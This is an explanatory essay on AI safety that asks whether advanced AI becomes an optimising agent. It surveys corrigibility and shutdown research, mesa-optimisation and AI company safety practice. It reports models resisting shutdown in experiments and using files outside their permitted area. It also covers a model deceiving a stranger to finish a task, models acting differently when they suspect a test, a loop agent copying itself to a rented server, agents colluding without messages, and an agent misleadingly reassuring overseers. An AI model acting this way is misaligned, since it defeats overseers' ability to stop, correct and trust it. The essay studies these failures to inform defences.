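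- If it is fixated on the assigned task, it should break the rule only when that helps to get the program published. It should lose interest if somebody cancels the job.
- If it has a learned habit of getting round obstacles, it may break the rule even when doing so achieves nothing, because similar actions earned rewards in training.

Most of the cases Anthropic described fit fixation or habit better than a standing goal, because the models were working on assigned tasks when something blocked them. One of its smaller models submitted false information to a public body, which served no obvious long-range goal.

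In the Institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), researchers replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't make it attack less often. If the model had attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved, the information should have reduced the attacks, unless the model didn't believe it. Yet when researchers asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Its stated values had little effect on what it did, much as the rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment had little effect on the quality of the work.

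None of this rules out a standing goal. To find one, researchers would have to give the same model many unrelated tasks and check whether it kept producing the same unwanted result. A model so fixated on a routine job that it will deceive a stranger to finish it may also do serious damage, whether or not it has any goal that lasts beyond the job.

### Lower rates and suspicious models

Newer Claude models attacked less often when the Institute replayed the July incident. In separate tests that Help Net Security described in November 2026, Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Such a large drop within a few months suggests that developers can change this behaviour substantially. We would expect a smaller drop if the behaviour came from a goal that the model protected from training.

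The averages don't show how consistent the behaviour was. A model could misbehave every time in 39% of scenarios and never in the rest. Something about those scenarios would be reliably triggering the misbehaviour, and the model's error-incoherence would be zero. Or it could misbehave at random in 39% of its attempts at every scenario, which would give an error-incoherence of 61%. We would need repeated attempts at the same scenarios to tell these cases apart. The two cases would also call for different remedies, because developers can look for a trigger in the first, while in the second even a scenario that has gone well many times remains risky.

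Another possible explanation for the lower rates is that the models have become better at recognising tests. The newer models in the Institute's replay said more often that they were being tested. According to the Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

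Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 960 of 1,000 test runs. If it misbehaves in 1% of those 960 runs and in half of the other 40, it misbehaves in about 3% of runs overall. People who saw only that figure would think the model was fairly safe, but it might misbehave half the time in ordinary use, where it has no reason to suspect a test. These numbers are invented, and a model that mentions a test may not behave differently because of it. But we can't tell from a low overall rate whether suspecting a test changes how the model behaves.

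Telling a model that a situation is real may not solve the problem, because the model may treat the reassurance as part of the test. Researchers can instead compare runs in which the model seems suspicious with similar runs in which it doesn't, but when it seems suspicious in 96% of runs, there are few others to study. Records of ordinary use are a better check. Anthropic's October report included incidents from its internal use of Claude, so some of the unintended actions happened outside evaluations.

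## Would another kind of system turn into an optimising agent?

An AI system that starts without a lasting goal might later acquire one. Customers might prefer agents, training might produce an agent that nobody intended, a system might rewrite itself, or a programmer might assemble an agent from parts that are not agents. Developers have already turned text predictors into agents by running them in loops, and researchers have found planning inside networks that nobody designed to plan. But nobody has clearly documented such a system acquiring a fixed goal beyond the tasks people gave it.

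### Do customers prefer agents?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought developers could build very advanced AI as a "tool" rather than an agent, and that this would be much safer. A tool works out which action would score highest and shows the result to a person, whereas an agent then takes that action. His model of a tool AI was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes to an address and displays the best one.

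The writer Gwern disagrees, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, partly because people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, would rather be taken to the destination than given directions. People also slow a system down when they have to approve its actions, and the delay matters more as AI improves. If an AI takes 50 minutes to write a software fix and a programmer takes 10 minutes to check it, skipping the check shortens the job from 60 minutes to 50. Once the AI needs only one minute, skipping the check shortens the job from 11 minutes to one.

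Costs add to this pressure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI job is falling at least fourfold a year. If it keeps falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years, but the programmer's wages won't fall that fast.

The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

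Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose their own data, computation and actions. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0° and 1,000° at which a material fails. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures typically needs about 2,000 tests to narrow the answer to one degree, while a system that chooses each temperature to halve the remaining range needs ten. Likewise, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only when it played against itself and could try moves that people hadn't.

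This second argument supports a much weaker kind of agency than the first. A rule that halves a range of temperatures chooses its own data, but it has no goal that could lead it to resist shutdown. Most of the information in language models also came from fixed text that they did not select. Gwern accepts that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and recommends it mainly for learning to control things.

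Drexler answered the economic argument in his 2019 report. He argued that customers pay for services and no single service needs every ability, so a collection of narrower systems, including bounded agents, could supply anything a general agent could. He also did not think the need for speed would make leaders lose control of strategy, because a strategy can authorise fast responses in advance, as nuclear planning does. He expected leaders to keep that control unless somebody forced them out, because giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

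The AI market in 2026 supports Gwern's claim that people want AI to act. Developers sell agents that edit files, run programs and fix their own mistakes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI labs build agents because users want them. Many coding agents ask for permission before running a risky command but let users turn these requests off, which is a small example of what Gwern describes.

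But Drexler is right that most of these customers want a job done and want to be able to change or cancel it. An agent whose goal nobody could change would be a worse product. The exceptions are open-ended jobs, such as making as much money as possible, where a customer might not want the agent to stop. Drexler didn't think weak demand would prevent general agents. He wrote in 2019 that so many people wanted to create them that somebody probably would, unless others actively prevented it.

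### Can training produce an optimiser?

Market pressure affects what people choose to build, but training could produce an optimiser that nobody chose to build. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Many trained networks may be similar, because training did the searching and the finished network only applies the rules that training found. But training could also find a network that does its own searching, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser.

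They expect this to be more likely when a network has to deal with many different situations. In their simplified model, training chooses *x* to maximise

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total search effort available to training, measured by how many times it can halve the set of possible behaviours. N is the number of situations, each of which needs different behaviour. *x* is the amount of search the network does in each situation, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build that ability. Training must divide its remaining effort among all the situations, while the network can put all its search into the one it is facing.

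Suppose training has 1,000 units of optimisation power (P), and building a network that can do 10 units of search uses 500 of them. If there are 10 situations, training a network without search gives each situation 1,000/10 = 100 units, and training one that searches gives each 500/10 + 10 = 60, so fixed habits are better. If there are 1,000 situations, the figures are 1 and 10.5, so the searching network is much better. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training separate systems for narrow tasks, as in Drexler's model, might make mesa-optimisers less likely.

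A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one its developers rewarded. Suppose developers reward a network for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The network may learn to look for doors, or for anything red. It would earn full reward in training with either objective, but only the first would still lead it to the doors if they were blue.

Training might never produce such a network, because it usually improves a network in small steps and half a search procedure may be useless. Searching also takes time whenever the network runs, so developers who reward speed will favour networks that rely on habits instead. Hubinger and colleagues say it's unclear whether internal search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

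In 2019 this was almost entirely theoretical. Researchers have since found clear evidence of learned planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a planning procedure. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, which way it would later push a box. Sometimes the network formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was unworkable. The researchers could also steer the network by changing the activity that represented its plan.

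*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the procedure used by a network of the same design. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can take over. When the researchers repeatedly cleared the memory of the 59 channels that store paths, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Clearing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. After the researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, the network could solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

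These experiments show that training can create planning that nobody programmed. It's less clear that the network is an optimiser in the strict sense, because it extends paths and lets strong ones suppress weak ones rather than scoring complete plans against an explicit objective. Its plans also concern only the puzzle.

The evidence about hidden planning in language models is harder to interpret. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) warns that researchers can sometimes predict a model's later words from its internal activity even if it isn't planning. The later numbers in 0, 2, 4, 6 are predictable, for example, but a model can write them without a plan. The paper therefore counts a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word and to prepare for it. A plan to write "umbrella", for instance, should make the model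 write "an" rather than "a" first.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found information compatible with planning in some language models, and found that a chess network had learned to look ahead. How far ahead language models plan seems to depend on the task. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that signs of planning weakened sharply with distance when two models generated random samples. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), small models trained on an artificial grammar mainly planned the next few words, but models trained to find paths looked further ahead.

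A model that plans only a short way ahead internally can still plan a whole day's work in its written notes. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that as developers train AI to be more effective, it becomes more driven. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. o1 was strikingly persistent, but it was still pursuing an assigned task. The planning studies don't test for a goal that lasts from one task to the next. Researchers also still disagree about how much later training changes the network's own goals and how much it only selects the character the network plays.

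### Would a system rewrite itself?

Omohundro expected that any system able to revise itself would remove its own inconsistencies, because they waste resources it could use for its goals. Suppose a delivery company's AI pays $6 to save an hour on one route but refuses to pay $4 to save an hour on another. It could save the same time for $2 less by swapping the two decisions. If it can edit its own code, it might start using a single price for an hour on every route. After thousands of such edits, a loose collection of rules could become something close to an expected-utility maximiser.

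The argument works only if the AI already wants to save money overall. If it applies a separate rule to each route, it has no reason to compare the routes, however good it is at programming. The company loses $2, but avoiding that loss isn't one of the AI's goals. Self-modification could sharpen an existing preference, but this argument gives no reason to think it would create one, and the same is true of the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes.

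Even if the AI does aim to be consistent, that won't give it goals beyond today's deliveries, so a perfectly consistent system might still stop working every evening.

Even if an AI has no motive of its own to improve AI software, developers can order it to. Drexler thinks it is misleading to call this *self*-improvement, because the better system is a product of the first and need not share its purposes. Genewein and colleagues think it's plausible that models already produce better training data for the next generation. If so, AI is already improving AI, but towards an aim that people set.

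There seems to be no documented case of a system rewriting its own preferences to make them consistent without being told to. Omohundro's claim is therefore a conjecture about systems that already resemble optimising agents. The claim would matter more if AI ran most AI research with little supervision, because a system with a slight preference about the future could build a successor with a stronger one.

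### A loop around a predictor

A programmer can build an optimising agent out of a predictor without changing the predictor at all. Suppose a village hall needs to raise $10,000 for a new roof by Friday. The treasurer writes a short program that repeats these steps:

1. Send the predictor the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and request ten possible next actions.
2. For each action, request the probability that the hall will have the money by Friday if the program takes that action.
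3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record.

In the first round, a cake sale gets 5%, emailing past donors gets 30% and applying for a loan gets 45%. The program applies for the loan. The bank refuses because the application needs a second signature, and the refusal goes into the record.

In the next round, emailing the donors gets 35%. The record also shows that the treasurer's computer switches off at six every evening. A good planner would notice this, so the predictor's list includes copying the program to a rented server, where it could answer donors' questions overnight. This option gets 40%, so the program copies itself.

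Neither part of the system wants to survive. The predictor only answered questions, and the program contains nothing about servers. But together they did what Omohundro expected his chess robot to do, and for the same reason.

The third step makes the program an optimising agent. If it instead carried out the action a village treasurer would be most *likely* to take, it would probably email the donors and finish for the day. That version would play a character with ordinary scruples. Many current agents are closer to this version, because the model writes its next action directly and no separate code compares the expected results. But when developers reward a model for results, they push it towards the actions that work best.

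Errors are the main practical obstacle. One bad estimate can send the program in a useless direction, and a weak predictor may never recover. This objection has become less convincing as models have become able to complete longer tasks.

People have already built agents from predictors. Today's commercial agents consist of a model run in a loop, and many of them stop when the task ends. A programmer could build one that never stops by leaving out the stopping condition, so giving an agent a lasting goal this way requires no discovery about how training works.

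### Is a plan dangerous if no agent made it?

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical text predictor with no wants and no memory between answers. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the predictor recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it supplies a short program that would request ideas from the predictor, request code for each idea, and run all the code.

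The user doesn't run it. If they did, it might crash or place a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst version of the story, some of the new programs detect that they are badly coordinated, write better versions of themselves, spread to other computers and shut down the less organised programs.

Training made the model in the story good at answering questions, and a program that acts as an agent is a good answer to this one. The model never tries to become an agent itself. An earlier post, *Tools want to become agents*, explains why an agent is a good answer more generally. The best plan uses the available resources as effectively as possible, and the AI itself is one of the user's most powerful resources.

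The essay concludes that the main danger comes from searching very effectively for ways to reach a target, and that an agent is just the most convenient way to carry out what the search finds. For example, if the user forbids the model to call itself, the best plan may call a different model instead. If the user asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, the advice may lead to a technology that can kill everyone.

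A search can become more dangerous without becoming any more like an agent if it considers more plans. Suppose one plan in a thousand would do something terrible that its score doesn't count, and these plans score highest because they break limits that other plans stay within. A search through ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. A search through 10,000 plans will almost certainly find one and rank it first.

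One commenter objected that most highly optimised results are harmless, since even an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is only a number on paper. The essayist replied that such a measurement is safe because there are few things it could be, whereas a plan can involve almost anything. The danger therefore depends on how wide the search is and whether the score includes the harm.

Another commenter thought the essay separated planning from acting too sharply, because people have to keep thinking while they carry out a plan. The author answered that the program in the story chooses its actions as it goes. This answer defends the story well, but it makes the program an agent, so it doesn't support the claim about plans on paper. If something goes wrong with a printed plan for a factory, people have to adapt it, and each time they do, they have a chance to notice the danger and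 stop.

People may not notice a plan's dangers, however. Gwern cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a tool's summary of its plan may leave out the drawback that matters most to people. Without an agent to carry it out, a plan is therefore most dangerous when people can't judge it, or when they can carry it out in one quick step, such as running a program. The paperclip disaster is a thought experiment, and the claim that strong enough search would usually find dangerous plans is still conjecture. But the argument shows that restricting a system to advice isn't enough to make it safe.

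### Could an agent come apart?

An optimising agent could also turn into a society of agents. Suppose one is running the cancer programme and copies itself to get more done, with one copy managing the laboratory and another the budget. They begin with the same goal, but each continues to learn from its own results. The budget copy learns to cancel experiments, while the laboratory copy learns to run more of them. After a year they may be working against each other.

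If Bostrom is right that agents protect their goals from change, an agent that foresaw this would have reason to prevent it. It could stop the copies from learning, or regularly replace them with new copies of the original. Either way, it would lose some of the benefit of their learning. It could instead delegate the work to bounded services, which it might find easier to control than other agents, as people might. The programme would then be a set of services with an optimising agent in charge.

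Developers routinely train copies of one model into versions that behave differently. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, a small amount of training on insecure code changed how GPT-4o answered unrelated questions. In these cases, people caused the divergence. No one has documented an optimising agent splitting into parts with conflicting goals, and researchers would need to identify an optimising agent with a lasting goal before they could observe such a split.

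## How does the choice of model change safety work?

The company that gave a superintelligence a year to find a cancer drug has to choose its safety measures before it knows what kind of system it has. Under each of the five models, it would run different tests before the work starts and intervene in a different place when something goes wrong.

| If the system is | Failure to expect | What to test beforehand | Where to intervene |
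|---|---|---|---|
| An optimising agent | It prevents or evades the order to stop | Whether it lets people stop it when it could prevent them | Training, before it gets access to laboratories |
| A set of services | A planner produces a harmful plan and nobody checks it | Whether independent critics find faults that testers hide in plans | The approval of each plan |
| A predictor | New wording brings out a harmful character | Behaviour across many prompts and roles | Prompts, training data and the code around the model |
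| A society | Agents collude, or copy one another's cheating | Groups as large as those the company will run | Permissions, hiring rules and shared records |
| An environment | Staff can no longer run or judge the programme | Whether the hospitals can manage for a week without it | Staffing, contracts and law |

Each model also makes a kind of failure easy to miss. With the agent model, it is harm that involves no resistance from the system. Suppose the system halts as soon as the company orders it to, and 300 trial patients miss their doses because only the system had the schedule. If the company had tested only for obedience, it would have counted the shutdown as a success.

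Under the services model, it is easy to overlook abilities that a task doesn't require. The company would check every task's scope and budget, but might not ask what else the general AI model doing the task could do. If the divisions hold, they greatly help safety work. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that people could then use safety tools as capable as the systems they check, because no single component would need to be trustworthy.

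With the predictor model, the danger is an aim that reinforcement learning has built into the network itself. Changing the prompt wouldn't remove it.

The society model makes it easy to overlook the case in which the members act as one. Levine describes programs that can cooperate without exchanging messages, so the company might miss a conspiracy if it only monitors what agents send each other. In the game these programs play, each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if each can read the other's code and follows the rule "cooperate only if the other program is identical to me", two copies will cooperate. This is useful in a trade but dangerous when one copy is supposed to be inspecting the other. Goals can also spread between agents. Levine reports that in a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of agents adopted another agent's goal of hacking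 the site, which no human had supplied.

The environment model makes it easy to overlook how fast an AI system could act. For example, a company that tracks its dependence on AI from year to year could miss a single system that takes control in a week.

### Building an agent that accepts correction

The agent model has led to its own research programme, which tries to remove an agent's reasons for resisting correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it meets four conditions. It tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems.

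"Corrigibility" rejects the obvious solution of penalising deception. An agent that still had a reason to mislead people would look for ways the penalty didn't cover, and the paper argues that running such a search is unwise even if it is likely to fail. It compares adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

A simplified version of the problem involves an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers give it one utility function that applies until someone presses the button, and another that applies afterwards and rewards shutting down. The difficulty is choosing the size of that reward.

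Suppose the agent runs the drug programme, a finished drug is worth 10 to it, and there is a 50% chance that the company will press the button. The agent can leave the company alone, send misleadingly reassuring reports that cut the chance to 10%, or do something alarming that raises it to 90%. Either of the last two takes time away from research, so the drug would be worth only 9.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the company alone | Reassure it | Alarm it |
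|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 18 | 14.0 | 9.9 | **17.1** |

For example, reassuring the company when the reward is 2 gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. The agent does best by keeping people away from the button if the reward is low, and by frightening them into pressing it, perhaps by causing real harm, if the reward is high.

In this example, the agent leaves the company alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. The cheaper manipulation becomes, the closer the reward has to be to 10. The right reward also changes as the work goes on. If a good laboratory result raises the drug's value to 20, a reward of 10 is too low.

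Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a correction that keeps the two sides equal. The programmers add this amount to the shutdown reward:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here *a* is the agent's action, U_N is its normal utility, U_S is its utility for shutting down, and E is the expected value in each case. The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it will shut down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

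Because the correction makes up for whatever the agent would lose in a shutdown, it also leaves the agent with no reason to protect its ability to shut down. For example, an agent writing software for laboratory robots would leave out the stop command if that saved even a second of work.

The other fault is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed whenever things go badly. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected value is 5 if the agent only watches. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10, and the correction would make a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. In the drug programme, it might arrange a safety scare for every trial that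 was about to fail.

Soares and colleagues concluded that no known design met all their requirements. Nayebi (2026) restates those requirements as the starting point for newer work on corrigibility.

### An agent that doesn't compare long lives with short ones

These difficulties depend on the agent being able to compare any two outcomes. Elliott Thornley, who showed that agents can have incomplete preferences without suffering sure losses, wants to use such preferences to solve the shutdown problem. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible histories that end in shutdown after the same amount of time. The agent might prefer producing two drugs in the year before shutdown to producing one, but it would have no preference between any history that ends after one year and any that ends after two, however productive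 either was.

His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two. An ordinary maximiser resists, because the expected total is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it allows shutdown.

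Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each length of life. If its life is short, allowing shutdown gives one paperclip and resisting gives none. If its life is long, allowing shutdown gives three and resisting gives two. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is still useless to us.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer life won't give anything up to change its chances of a long one, just as someone with no preference among the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. One objection is that the agent picks at random between such lives, so it would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that real actions only make each length of life more or less likely.

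With a few more conditions, he proves that the agent picks the option with the highest value of

Σ uₗ(option)

where uₗ is the option's expected utility if the agent's life has length *l*. The chance of each length doesn't appear in the sum. The agent can still invest for the future. Suppose it can earn its user $1 today or $3 tomorrow, and might be switched off tonight. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 over the two possible lengths, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also recommends incomplete preferences, but for an agent whose aim is to satisfy the preferences that people signal to it.

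Thornley considers how the design could fail. The agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the best site, so he recommends having several ways to shut it down. The agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown, but he expects it to copy itself instead, because copying is easy and the copies would share its neutrality.

A harder case is an agent that treats surviving a fight as evidence of its own power. It may then expect ten paperclips from a long life if it resisted, but only three if it didn't. Allowing shutdown is no longer better for both lengths of life, so the proof doesn't apply. Thornley replies that winning with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would resist only feebly. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how agents will reason, not a theorem. The design also covers only shutdown,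 so an agent might still hide its work from an inspector who could slow it down without switching it off.

### Does the training work?

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) first showed the method working on simple agents, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to larger networks and language models. During training, the agent does the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. Each time, it chooses how long to run before shutdown, and its reward shrinks whenever it repeats an earlier choice. It therefore earns the most by choosing a length at random and then doing the task as well as possible in that time.

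Agents that collected coins in small mazes learned this fairly well. In new mazes, they also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, by 11% or 17% depending on the training algorithm.

The results for language models are weaker. The researchers found that the order of the options had partly caused their original results, so they repeated the experiments and published new figures in October 2026. In one test question, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown and a 35% chance of a late one. It can spend time writing a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%. The script raises the brief's expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would never write it, because it lowers the score from 3 to 1 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 7 if it comes late.

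*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that four small language models gave something up to influence their shutdown in 86% to 98% of answers after conventional training, and in 66% to 93% after the new training. When they had less to gain, the ranges were 71% to 93% after conventional training and 45% to 73% after the new training. Two models fell below 50% on this easier test, which suggests that the new training didn't just make their choices more random. But every model still tried to influence its shutdown in at least 45% of answers, which is far too often for a safeguard. The models were also only choosing between written options, and nobody has yet tested whether the training changes what a capable agent does during real work.

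The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the design makes an agent less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a small maze where pressing a button gives the agent more time. A neutral agent takes the shorter life half the time, however many coins it could collect in the longer one. The experiments' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares the agent only with others that live equally long. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to measure ordinary usefulness too.

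In the drug programme, a neutral agent wouldn't spend an hour repairing a cooling fault that might shut down its computers. The company's engineers could fix the fault themselves if they noticed it. Thornley can say that the agent isn't being irrational, since it doesn't prefer a longer life, but its user may well want it to keep running.

### Would an agent ignore a warning?

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as serious as the theorems suggest. In the models of Soares and Thornley, the agent decides whether to stop based only on whether it would do better by continuing. Thorstad argues that a request to stop also gives the agent new information. If it cares about people at all, an urgent request should make it think a disaster is more likely. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. The dog doesn't always do what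 he wants, but it won't kill him.

The analogy shows that an imperfectly trained agent can still obey an important order, but not that AI training will produce such an agent. Dogs come from thousands of years of selection for living with people, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training may leave an AI with no concern for people. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish this lack of concern, and that defenders have to argue for it separately. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that feasible technical solutions would remove the threat in the theorems of Turner and colleagues.

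Experiments on existing models support both sides. Thorstad examines one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they instructed Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else, its rate fell to 2%.

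Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions also explained how to allow it. An agent protecting its own goal should have resisted anyway, unless it was hiding the goal. These models seem to have resisted because they were trying to finish their task, which fits the evidence that models fixate on assigned work. Since the result depends so much on the task and the wording, testing shutdown in many settings would help. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test.

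### The cost of preparing for the wrong system

The company could prepare for an optimising agent that never appears, or it could fail to prepare and then meet one. These mistakes may have very different costs. The losses in this table are invented for illustration:

| | The system is an optimising agent with a harmful goal | It isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The company prepares | 105 | 5 |
| It doesn't prepare | 1,000 | 0 |

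Preparing costs 5 in either case, through slower research and extra tests, and prevents 90% of the damage a harmful agent would do. It is worthwhile if

p > C / (L × e)

where p is the chance of such an agent, C is the cost of preparing, L is the loss without preparation, and e is the share of that loss that preparation prevents. Here the threshold is 5 / (1,000 × 0.9), or about 0.6%. If the company thinks the chance is 5%, its expected loss is 10 if it prepares and 50 if it doesn't.

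But the loss from preparing might be much greater than 5. If preparing delays a good cancer drug by a year, patients who could have lived will die. Suppose that loss is 60, the loss that preparing guards against is 400, and preparing prevents half of it. The threshold rises to 30%. With the same 5% chance, the expected loss is now 70 if the company prepares and 20 if it doesn't.

One objection is that the answer depends on p and L, which nobody can measure for a superintelligence. Someone who sets L high enough can justify almost any cost at almost any probability. Thorstad similarly complains that pessimism about agents, combined with strong views about catastrophe, can lead people to accept expensive safeguards they don't need. The table also leaves out what else the company could buy with the money it spends on making one agent corrigible, such as staff who could run the trials without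 it. Genewein and colleagues point out that their routes to superintelligence could run in parallel, so the company may face several kinds of failure at once.

The formula is more useful for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether to worry. Rehearsing a shutdown every month takes little effort and would help under most of the models, since it could reveal an agent that resists shutdown, a subcontractor that can't be stopped or a hospital that can no longer manage without the system. The company could justify the rehearsals even if it thought an optimising agent very unlikely. Training a system to be neutral about its own survival has a drawback whenever staying on is useful, so justifying it requires a higher probability of an optimising agent or better evidence that the training works.

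### Which model do companies use?

AI companies mostly sell systems that carry out tasks for customers, as we would expect under the services model, but much of their safety work guards against something closer to an agent. For example, Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

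Microsoft's draft has a rule about accepting shutdown, which a translation program that stops after every page wouldn't need, so the draft allows for systems that have some reason to continue. That reason needn't be a lasting goal, because the rule about failing a task also applies to a model fixated on today's job, the kind of misbehaviour that companies have actually seen. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published in September, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

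In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. According to The Next Web, he thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. This approach depends less on knowing what kind of system a superintelligence is, much as a bank limits what its employees can do without first working out which of them are dishonest.

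Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November also looked for agent-like behaviour. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Its evidence included tests, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, of whether the model would stay within its permitted area. Such tests can detect rule-breaking, but they can't show whether it comes from a lasting goal, a fixation or a habit. Anthropic also said that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. That matters most if the model is an optimising agent, because only then would we expect it to behave well in tests as part of a plan.

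These rules and tests mainly concern what Levine calls steerability, which is how predictably people can direct one system. Levine distinguishes this from cooperativeness, a property of a whole society of people and AIs. Even if every copy of Mythos 5.2 passed the sandbox test, a thousand copies could collude, or a hospital could lose the ability to run its own trials.
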